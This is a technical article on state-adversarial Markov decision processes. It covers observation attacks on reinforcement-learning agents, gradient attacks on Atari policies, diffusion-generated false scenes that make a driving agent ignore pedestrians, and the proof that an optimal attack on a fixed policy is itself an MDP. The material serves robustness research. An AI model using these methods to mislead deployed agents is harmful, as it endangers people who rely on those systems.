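# State-Adversarial Markov Decision Processes and the Optimal Attack on an Agent's Observations

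## Background: decision processes, policies and attacks on what an agent observes

A state-adversarial Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent whose observations are altered at every step by an attacker, within fixed limits and without changing the world itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model to study attacks on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from trial and reward. If the agent's way of choosing actions is fixed, finding the most damaging false observations is an ordinary Markov decision process, a kind of planning problem that mathematicians have known how to solve since the 1950s.

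### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts again and again in an environment that responds partly by chance. It consists of:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$, both finite in what follows;
- transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the number the agent collects on that transition;
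- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on the transitions. The next state depends on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy, which textbooks usually call stationary, uses only the current observation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, that observation is the state $s$, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. A history-dependent policy may also use all earlier observations and actions. Either kind can be deterministic, with a single action for each input, or random.

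The value of a policy from state $s$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. Discounting keeps these sums finite: a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

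Nobody has to add up infinite sums to find a value. For a memoryless policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big).$$

The value of a state is the expected reward of one step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The inner sum is $Q_\pi(s,a)$. Each state gives one linear equation, so solving the system gives the exact values.

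Take a machine that is either running or broken, with $\gamma=0.9$. In normal operation it earns 1 per step and keeps running; in overdrive it earns 2 once and breaks, and a broken machine earns nothing ever again. Under the policy "always normal", the value $V$ of the running state solves $V=1+0.9V$, so $V=10$, and the two action values are

$$Q(\text{running},\text{normal})=1+0.9\times 10=10,$$
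$$Q(\text{running},\text{overdrive})=2+0.9\times 0=2.$$

Overdrive has the larger immediate reward and is much the worse choice.

### Why memory and randomness do not help

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), proves that every discounted Markov decision process with finitely many actions and countably many states has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. From every starting state, this single policy is at least as good as any other, including policies that use history or randomness.

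The short proof that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives for the finite case starts from a function $V^*$ that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which a maximum replaces the average over the policy's actions:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big).$$

No policy, however elaborate, has a value above $V^*(s)$ from state $s$. Suppose the agent follows a policy for one step from $s$ and then stops, with a final reward of $V^*(s')$ for the state $s'$ it has reached. Whatever the history, the policy can only choose a probability distribution over the actions at that step. The expected return is therefore a weighted average of the quantities inside the maximum, so it is at most the largest of them, $V^*(s)$. If the agent takes two steps before it stops, the same bound applies at the second step, and the argument extends to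 any number of steps. After $n$ steps the final reward has weight $\gamma^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the expected return converges to the policy's true value and the bound holds for that value too.

A policy that assigns one maximising action to each state is deterministic and memoryless. It meets the bound with equality at each step, so its value is $V^*$. Where two actions tie for the maximum, choosing any mixture of them is also optimal, so Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy.

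The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is the Markov property, which means that once the state is known, the past gives no further information about the future. The second, which is easier to overlook, is that the decision maker observes the state. This second assumption fails for an agent whose observations are under attack, but it still holds for an attacker who can see the true state. That explains much of the difference in difficulty between attacking a policy and choosing one that withstands attack.

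### Value iteration

The proof took $V^*$ for granted. Value iteration shows that it exists and computes it. The method starts from any guess $V_0$ and feeds it repeatedly through the right-hand side of the optimality equation:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_k(s')\big).$$

Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any action, the expected values of the next state then also differ by at most $d$, since averaging cannot widen the largest gap, and discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma d$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the bound either. Each round therefore shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, a property called contraction. This implies that exactly one function satisfies the optimality equation, and that the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k$ times the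 initial error.

For the machine, if every value starts at zero, the value of the running state is 2, 2.8 and 3.52 after the first three rounds and converges to 10. Overdrive looks better in the first round because future value is still counted as zero, but normal operation looks better from the second round on. The errors after those three rounds are 8, 7.2 and 6.48, so the method finds the right policy long before it finds the right values.

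In a real problem $V^*$ is unknown, so we cannot compute the guess's error directly, but we can measure how much the guess changes each round. Grand-Clément shows that if no state's value changes by more than $\tau(1-\gamma)$ in a round, the guess before that round was within $\tau$ of $V^*$. Choosing the action that looks best under that guess in each state then gives a policy that falls short of the optimum by at most $2\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18\tau$ for $\gamma=0.9$. The same reasoning holds with a minimum in place of the maximum, and the iteration then finds the lowest return that any choice of actions can produce.

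Each round takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the number of rounds grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is practical for a thousand states but not for a video game in which each possible screen image is a state. The method also requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. Reinforcement learning works from sampled experience instead, and deep reinforcement learning stores the policy or the action values in a neural network. The result is an approximation without the guarantees above.

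### Comparing action probabilities

An altered observation can harm an agent only by changing what the agent does, so some measure of that change is necessary. Total variation distance is the usual one. For two probability distributions $P$ and $P'$ over the actions it is half the summed absolute difference,

$$D_{TV}(P,P')=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-P'(a)|,$$

and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no action. It is also the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. If a policy gives two actions probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at the true state, and 0.7 and 0.3 at a false observation, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.2)=0.2$.

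A small total variation distance can still cause a large loss of value. Suppose the first action runs the machine normally and the second runs it in overdrive. With probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the Bellman equation is $V=0.9(1+0.9V)+0.1\times 2$, and the running state is worth about 5.79. With 0.7 and 0.3, it is worth about 3.51. The shift of 0.2 removes almost two fifths of the value because it recurs at every step, so the machine lasts 3.3 steps on average instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues use total variation distance to bound such losses for policies in general.

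### False observations

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their model with a car that steers by satellite positioning. An attacker feeds its navigation system coordinates a few metres from the car's true position. The policy picks a steering command that suits the false position, but the car carries it out from the true one and hits a wall that it would have cleared from the false position. At the next step, the car has a new true position and the attacker can supply another false reading.

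The false reading affects the car only through the command that the policy issues in response, and the car's true position determines where that command leads and what reward follows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that altering the pixels of a video game likewise does not move any object in the game's simulator. Ordinary sensor error also separates the observation from the true state, so an engineer may reasonably ask about the worst case over all errors of a given size even when nobody is tampering with the sensor.

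*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists observations as one target of attack, along with the environment, rewards, actions and policies. An attacker who changes only observations cannot alter the environment directly, for example by moving a wall, and can affect what happens only through the agent's responses to those observations.

### The gradient attacks of 2017

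The first attacks on the observations of trained policies came from image classification. Researchers there already knew that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and they could find such changes quickly with the fast gradient sign method. If a function is linear in its inputs and no input may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the function increases most when every input moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. A neural network is close to linear over short distances, so the method computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel.

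For a classifier the loss measures disagreement with the correct label. A frame from a video game has no correct label. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round this by assuming that the victim, the agent under attack, already plays well, and treated its preferred action as the correct one. Their altered observation is

$$\hat s = s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big),\qquad J(s)=-\log \pi(a_{\text{top}}|s),$$

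where $a_{\text{top}}$ is the action that the policy favours at $s$. The step makes that action less likely. They tried it on four Atari games with policies from three training algorithms. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of $\varepsilon=0.001$ per pixel often cut the score by half or more, and a change that small vanishes when one stores the picture in the usual 8-bit format.

The method treats each frame as a separate problem. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that an agent's current action affects what it observes later, and that an attack should be judged by how much reward the agent loses rather than how many of its actions change. In the game Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away. They attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. Across five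 games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame, with about a quarter as many interventions. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, also chose when to attack, using the victim's own value estimates. In Pong, altering about 120 frames per episode when the estimated value was high did far more harm than altering 125 at regular intervals.

Apart from bad timing, an attack can also go wrong by pushing the victim off its preferred action. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid world. One exit gives a reward of $+1$ and another $-1$, and the route to either passes through the same square, where the agent has to move right. A victim that plays well already moves right there. An attack that makes this move less likely also makes the bad exit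 harder to reach, so it cannot be the most damaging attack, even though it has its intended effect at that square.

Lin and colleagues formulated the problem of choosing when to intervene and how to alter each observation so that the expected total reward over a whole episode is as low as possible. They judged it too hard to solve because its size grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so they used heuristics instead. They also built an attack that plans ahead to steer the victim towards a state the attacker has picked beforehand, but that state need not be where the victim loses most. By the end of 2017 it was clear that small changes to observations could ruin a trained policy, but nobody could say how close a given attack came to the most damaging one possible.

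## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

To say what the most damaging attack is, one first has to say what the attacker may do. Zhang and colleagues settled this in 2020 by adding one ingredient to an ordinary Markov decision process: a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which lists the observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. A state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, therefore has six parts:

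$$(S,A,B,R,p,\gamma).$$

The other five keep their usual meaning. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that assigns to each true state $s$ an observation $\nu(s)$ in $B(s)$. The victim then chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. False observations are also members of $S$, so a policy trained on true states still gives an action for each of them.

### One time step

Each step runs in a fixed order:

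1. The environment is in state $s_t$. The attacker sees it and picks an observation $\hat s_t=\nu(s_t)$ from $B(s_t)$.
2. The victim receives $\hat s_t$ instead of $s_t$, and draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s_t)$.
3. The environment draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)$ and pays the victim $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$.

If both $\pi$ and $\nu$ are fixed, the two together amount to a single ordinary policy, one that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The Bellman equation therefore carries over with one change, $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$ inside the policy:

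$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big).$$

The victim's nominal value $V_\pi(s)$ is its expected discounted return without an attack. The optimal attack is the $\nu$ that minimizes $V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ for every state $s$, and this minimum is the victim's worst-case value. A single $\nu$ can do this for all states because the attacker's problem is itself a Markov decision process.

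### What the model assumes about the attacker

The attacker sees the true state and knows the victim's policy. Zhang and colleagues also assume that $\nu$ is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The gradient attacks of 2017 mostly fit this description, because the victim's network is fixed after training and the same frame therefore always gets the same alteration. Determinism is assumed only for convenience, since the analysis also covers an attacker who randomises. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues left the formal analysis of attackers who remember earlier steps to future work.

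These assumptions favor the attacker. A real intruder may have a poor view of the true state or no copy of the policy, and sensor noise is not chosen to cause harm. The assumptions are useful for a guarantee because an attacker who knows less but is limited to the same perturbation sets can do no more damage. The worst-case value is therefore a lower bound on the agent's value under any such attacker or noise.

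### Choosing the perturbation set

The definition allows $B(s)$ to contain every state. The attacker could then show the same observation at every step, leaving a memoryless victim with no information about the current state. Zhang and colleagues remark that the problem can become trivial without a limit on $B(s)$. They intend it to be a set of states near $s$, such as all positions within a sensor's error range, so that the observation is inaccurate but still informative. If each $B(s)$ contains only $s$, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

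In experiments the set is usually a ball around the true state,

$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The norm here is the largest change in any one coordinate, so each sensor reading or pixel may change independently by up to the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues normalised the readings and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. For Atari games, with brightness between 0 and 1, they used $1/255$, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still defines its SA-MDP with the same ball, or with a Euclidean one, which limits the sum of the squared changes.

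The attacker's freedom within a given radius also depends on what counts as a state. Pixel attacks treat any array of brightness values as a possible observation. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, built a version of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, in which the attacker may show only screens that the game can produce. They set a Euclidean radius of 500, about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly over the screen. Even with this radius, they had to search through randomly generated starting positions to find two close enough for the attacker to show one in place of the other.

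A separate set for each state also means that altering one observation does not restrict how much the attacker can alter later ones. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead sets a single norm budget for the whole sequence of perturbations. The best alteration in a given state then depends on how much of the budget is left, so a function of the current state alone cannot describe the attacker.

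All of these limits measure numerical distance, which is a poor guide to what an image means. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defences look strong mainly because attacks confined to norm balls barely change what a picture shows. In their driving simulator, altering the camera image by up to $15/255$ per pixel adds obvious noise but leaves the pedestrians on the crossing in place. Their attack instead produces clean images of a different scene, using a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. One version deletes the pedestrians and another shows a view in which the car has already passed the crossing, and in both cases the car drives on when it should brake.

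The attacks were tested on Freeway against a defence that itself uses a diffusion model to clean up observations. Under a standard gradient attack with a budget of $15/255$, the defended agent scored 29.0, not far below the 34.1 of an ordinary agent under no attack. The version that alters the current scene lowered the score to 21.8, and the version that invents a false course of events lowered it to 10.6. So a policy's worst-case value over a norm ball can be a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who can change what the scene shows.

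An SA-MDP can accommodate part of this idea, because $B(s)$ need not be a ball. Sun and colleagues call an observation realistic if it lies close to some state that the environment can reach, whatever the current true state is. On its own, this condition would let the attacker show any plausible scene at any moment, which is almost no limit at all. They also want each false observation to be a possible successor of what the victim has already seen. This restricts the attacker, but it depends on past observations and not on $s$ alone, so their attacks go beyond the basic model.

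### How the model differs from its neighbours

A partially observable Markov decision process also hides the state from the agent. It adds a set of possible observations and a fixed probability $p(o|s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. This suits satellite positioning with random error, where the reading is off to the left about as often as to the right and an agent can average over several readings. An attacker, however, can push every reading towards the wall. Fixed probabilities cannot describe this, because the attacker's choice depends on the policy under attack, as both Zhang and colleagues and Kaplowitz and colleagues point out.

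In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state but does not know the exact transition probabilities, so it plans for the worst case within a set of possible probabilities. Zhang and colleagues consider this model better suited to changes in physical quantities such as mass or length. The two models differ in how much the policy can limit the harm. False observations cannot affect a victim that acts the same way whatever it sees, whereas no policy can change the transition probabilities, for example by making an icy road less slippery. The term "robust reinforcement learning" covers both problems, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that this often causes confusion.

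Grand-Clément explains that efficient algorithms for robust Markov decision processes rely on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. An SA-MDP has the corresponding property by construction, since each state has its own perturbation set. It would lose this property if the adversary had a single perturbation budget for the whole sequence.

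In a two-player Markov game, the agent and its opponent both see the true state and act on the environment. Some training schemes, for example, use an opponent that acts directly on the environment to prepare the agent for changes in mass or friction. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whereas the victim in an SA-MDP with a fixed attacker faces a partially observable one because it still cannot see the true state.

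The closest match to an SA-MDP is a game in which only one player sees the state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that every SA-MDP can be rewritten as such a game by splitting each step in two. The attacker picks the observation in the first half-step and the victim acts in the second, with the other player making a dummy move each time. Each half-step discounts by $\sqrt\gamma$, so a full step still discounts by $\gamma$.

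### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with an environment small enough to solve by hand. It has three states and two actions. $A_1$ stays in place and $A_2$ moves on around a cycle:

| True state | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | stay, reward 0 | go to $S_2$, reward 1 |
| $S_2$ | stay, reward 1 | go to $S_3$, reward 0 |
| $S_3$ | stay, reward 1 | go to $S_1$, reward 0 |

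The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any state as any other.

Without an attack, the best policy is to leave $S_1$ with $A_2$ and to stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ with $A_1$. It receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ from every state. No policy can do better, since the reward is never more than 1 per step.

Now suppose the attacker shows $S_1$ as $S_2$, and shows both $S_2$ and $S_3$ as $S_1$. A victim that starts in $S_2$ sees $S_1$, plays $A_2$ and moves to $S_3$ for no reward. In $S_3$ it sees $S_1$ again, plays $A_2$ and moves to $S_1$, also for no reward. In $S_1$ it sees $S_2$, plays $A_1$ and stays there forever without reward. Its value is therefore 0 from all three states, which is the worst case because rewards in this environment are never negative.

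A victim can instead choose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin at every observation. In each state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none, so the expected reward is 0.5 per step and the value is $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$. This is half of the nominal value, but the attacker cannot lower it, because the action probabilities are the same at every observation. Under attack, other policies do better from some states, and no policy in this environment is best from all of them.

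The transitions listed in the appendix to the 2020 paper do not match these values. In that list, $A_1$ moves the agent from $S_2$ to $S_3$ and back, but the rewards for $A_1$ are attached to staying in place. The supposedly optimal policy would then collect a single reward on leaving $S_1$ and nothing afterwards. The table above reproduces the paper's values of 100, 0 and 50, and is consistent with the paper's statement that an agent that always plays $A_1$ never changes state. Kaplowitz and colleagues reuse the example with $A_1$ staying in place.

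The total collapse depends on the unlimited perturbation sets. Suppose the attacker can only make $S_1$ and $S_2$ look like each other, and must show $S_3$ truthfully. A victim that starts in $S_1$ is still trapped there. If the victim starts in $S_2$, the attacker can at most trick it into moving to $S_3$, which loses it one reward. The victim then stays in $S_3$ and earns 1 per step, so the worst-case values of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are 0, 99 and 100.

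### Fragility without a neural network

The victim in this example is a table with three entries. It has no neural network for an attacker to exploit, and it is optimal when there is no attack. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two sources of weakness. The first is the function approximator, usually a neural network, which may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input. The second is an intrinsic weakness of the policy, which remains even if the agent reads its input perfectly.

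They show that the second kind also occurs with small perturbations. An agent in a grid world has to reach a goal worth $+1$ and avoid traps worth $-1$. Its policy is an exact solution, and the attacker may shift the observed position by only one square up, down, left or right. This is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly and keep it from the goal. Better perception would not help, because the agent already reads its observation correctly and the observation itself is false.

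How often this happens in realistic tasks is in dispute. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, observe that the true state and a slightly altered observation usually call for the same optimal action. They propose a smaller perturbation set that contains only observations of this kind,

$$B^*(s)=\{\hat s\in B(s):\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\},$$

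where $Q^*$ is the action value under optimal play without an attack. In the three-state environment the attacker would then have to show $S_1$ truthfully and could confuse only $S_2$ with $S_3$, and the optimal policy would keep its value of 100 everywhere. Under this restriction an exactly optimal policy loses nothing, so any damage must come from the victim's errors in approximating it.

Li and colleagues argue that the states they exclude make up a negligible share of complex tasks. That is plausible for faint pixel noise, which does not move the ball in Pong, and the 2021 paper also suggests that the network is the main weakness of Atari agents. It is much less plausible when a car beside a wall has a position error of a few metres, because the right steering command can change within that range, or when someone has removed the pedestrians from an image.

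## Why the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a decision process

When the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. If the true state is $s$ and the attacker shows the victim the observation $\hat s$, the victim picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\hat s)$, and the environment then moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. Averaging over the victim's actions gives a single transition probability from $s$ to $s'$ for each choice of $\hat s$. The attacker, who sees $s$ and chooses $\hat s$ at every step, therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, called the attack MDP. An optimal policy for this MDP is an optimal attack.

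### Origins of the reduction

According to McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, the first attacks on trained policies aimed mostly at damage in the current step. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, instead trained an attack to pursue a long-term goal. They placed a second neural network in front of a trained Pong player. This network receives the screen, computes a small alteration and passes the altered screen to the player. They treated the two networks as one new player, froze the victim's half, and trained the other half on a reward of the attacker's choosing. They used Q-learning, which estimates action values and so takes future rewards into account. The victim was thus already part of the attacker's environment, but Tretschk and colleagues wanted to steer it towards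 a goal and did not look for the lowest return an attack could cause.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, formulated the attacker's problem as a decision process. If the attacker knows the policy and the environment, standard planning methods can solve this process; otherwise, reinforcement learning can approximate the solution. Zhang and colleagues independently found the same reduction and proved it as Lemma 1 of their 2020 paper, which lists Russo and Proutiere's work as concurrent. The two versions differ mainly in how they keep the attacker within the perturbation set.

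The argument does not require a neural network; the agent could be a table with three entries. In the slides of a conference talk, *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) describe a "man in the middle" who intercepts what the environment sends to the agent and passes on something else.

### States, actions and transitions

The attack MDP keeps the states $S$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ of the original environment. Its state is the true state $s$, which the attacker sees, and its action is the observation $\hat s$ that the attacker shows the victim.

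The transition probabilities follow from the order of events within a step. Adding up over all the actions that the victim might take gives

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

The false observation appears only in the first factor, and the true state appears only in the second. Take the machine that breaks when the victim runs it in overdrive. If the victim chooses overdrive with probability 0.1 at the true observation and 0.3 at a false one, the attacker has two actions in the running state. Showing the true observation breaks the machine with probability 0.1, and showing the false one breaks it with probability 0.3.

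These probabilities depend only on $s$ and $\hat s$, so the process is Markov. It would not be if the victim remembered earlier observations, because the victim's response to $\hat s$ would then also depend on what the attacker had shown before.

### The attacker's reward

When the victim receives a reward $r$, the attacker receives $-r$. In the original environment, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the victim's action $a$, but the attack MDP's reward can depend only on $s$, the attacker's action $\hat s$, and $s'$. The attacker's reward must therefore be the average of $-R(s,a,s')$ over the actions the victim might have taken, given that the step ended in $s'$.

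The end state carries information about the action. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the victim took $a$, given $s$, $\hat s$ and $s'$, is

$$\Pr(a|s,\hat s,s')=\frac{\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)}{\sum_{b}\pi(b|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,b)}.$$

Averaging $-R(s,a,s')$ with these weights gives the reward in Lemma 1:

$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)}.$$

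Suppose that at $\hat s$ the victim takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The common action leads to $s'$ with probability 0.1, and the reward is then 1. The rare action leads to $s'$ with probability 0.9, and the reward is then 5. The victim reaches $s'$ through each action with probability 0.09, so an attacker who sees the step end in $s'$ should consider the two actions equally likely. Given $s'$, the victim's expected reward is therefore 3 and the attacker's is $-3$. Weighting the rewards by the policy alone would give the attacker $-1.4$, because it ignores that the rare action is more likely once the step is known to end in $s'$.

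If the denominator is zero, the step cannot end in $s'$, and any number will do for the reward. In every other case the denominator equals $\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)$, so it cancels as soon as we average over the next state:

$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)\,\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

Russo and Proutiere's version has no fraction because their rewards depend only on the state and the action. The two versions differ only in form, because Grand-Clément shows that in any ordinary Markov decision process, replacing each reward with its average over the next state doesn't change the problem.

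### Keeping the attacker within the limits

So far nothing stops the attacker from showing an observation outside $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any observation in $S$, but set the reward to a constant $C$ whenever $\hat s$ is not in $B(s)$. They describe $C$ only as a large negative constant in their 2021 paper, but the proof in their 2020 paper shows how large it has to be.

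Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and the highest reward in the environment. An attacker who always stays within the limits receives at least $-M$ per step, so its return is at least $-M/(1-\gamma)$. An attacker who shows a forbidden observation now receives $C$ for this step and at most $-m$ for each later step, so its return is at most $C-\gamma m/(1-\gamma)$. Breaking the limits is therefore always the worse choice if

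$$C-\frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma}<-\frac{M}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C<\frac{\gamma m-M}{1-\gamma}.$$

Zhang and colleagues also require $C<-M$, but this follows from the inequality above, since $m$ is at most $M$.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty $C$ has to be below $-10$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and below $-100$ for $\gamma=0.99$. It is not enough for $C$ to be worse than any single reward. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=-5$, and the victim earns 1 per step forever under every allowed observation, but one forbidden observation would stop it from earning anything again. The attacker then gets $-10$ by obeying the limits and $-5$ by breaking them, so the optimal policy under this penalty breaks them and is not a legal attack.

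Making $B(s)$ the attacker's action set in state $s$ removes the need for a penalty. Russo and Proutiere do this with a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and McMahan and colleagues with a general set of feasible manipulations. The theorems on Markov decision processes still hold when the available actions differ from state to state; Grand-Clément assumes a common set only to simplify the notation. The penalty and the restriction give the same optimal policies when $C$ is low enough, because no optimal policy then uses a forbidden observation. The rest of this section uses the restriction, which also avoids examining observations that can never be optimal.

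### Proof of the equivalence

Fix the victim's policy $\pi$ and let $\nu$ be any attacker that obeys the limits. Let $W_\nu(s)$ be the attacker's value in the attack MDP and, as before, let $V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ be the victim's value under this attack. We claim that $W_\nu(s)=-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ in every state.

In the attack MDP $\nu$ is a memoryless policy, so its value satisfies the usual Bellman equation,

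$$W_\nu(s)=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,\nu(s))\big(\hat R(s,\nu(s),s')+\gamma W_\nu(s')\big).$$

Now insert the definitions of $\hat p$ and $\hat R$. The denominator of the reward cancels against the transition probability, which leaves

$$W_\nu(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(-R(s,a,s')+\gamma W_\nu(s')\big).$$

Multiply both sides by $-1$:

$$-W_\nu(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma(-W_\nu(s'))\big).$$

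This is the Bellman equation of the SA-MDP for fixed $\pi$ and $\nu$, with $-W_\nu$ in place of $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$. That equation has exactly one solution, so $-W_\nu = V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ in every state. An attacker who maximises its own value $W_\nu$ therefore minimises the victim's value $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$.

The result extends to attackers that randomize or use the history. For any such attacker, a given sequence of true states and shown observations has the same probability in the SA-MDP as in the attack MDP. Given this sequence, the attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's expected reward. The attacker's expected discounted return in the attack MDP is therefore the negative of the victim's in the SA-MDP.

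### What the attacker gains from the reduction

The textbook results about optimal policies therefore apply to attacks too. An optimal attack exists, and at least one is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it always shows the agent the same false observation in a given true state. An attacker cannot do more damage by randomising.

By the same theorem, an attacker with a complete record of the past can also do no more harm to a fixed memoryless victim than one who looks only at the current state. Zhang and colleagues had left attackers with memory for future work.

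This also removes the obstacle that Lin and colleagues met in 2017, when they found that the size of their problem grew exponentially with the length of the episode. With ten allowed observations per step, an episode of 100 steps has $10^{100}$ possible sequences of false observations. An attacker who may intervene at every step needs only one observation for each state, and value iteration finds these without listing all the sequences.

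A single attack is also the worst for the victim from every starting state. An intruder who takes over a sensor halfway through an episode can therefore use the same attack as one who was there from the beginning. Grand-Clément calls this property uniform optimality and distinguishes it from optimality for one particular start. An attack that is optimal for only one start may show harmless observations in states it never reaches from there, so testing the victim with it from a different start may underestimate the possible damage.

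Uniform optimality also makes it possible to improve an attack one state at a time. If an attack does not yet minimize the victim's value from every state, then in some state a different observation lowers the victim's value there without raising it anywhere else. A search that measures only the return from a single start state can miss such improvements. Suppose the attacker must deceive the victim twice in a row to trap it. Neither deception alone changes the return from the start, so a search that alters one observation at a time finds no improvement. Changing the observation in the second state does lower that state's value, which a method that tracks the values of all states can detect.

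### The worst-case Bellman operator

Because the attacker's value is minus the victim's, we can drop the attack MDP's rewards and work directly with the victim's values. The maximum in the attacker's optimality equation then becomes a minimum. Zhang and colleagues define an operator $\mathcal L$, a rule that turns one table of values $V$ into another:

$$(\mathcal L V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big).$$

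The worst-case value is the table that $\mathcal L$ leaves unchanged.

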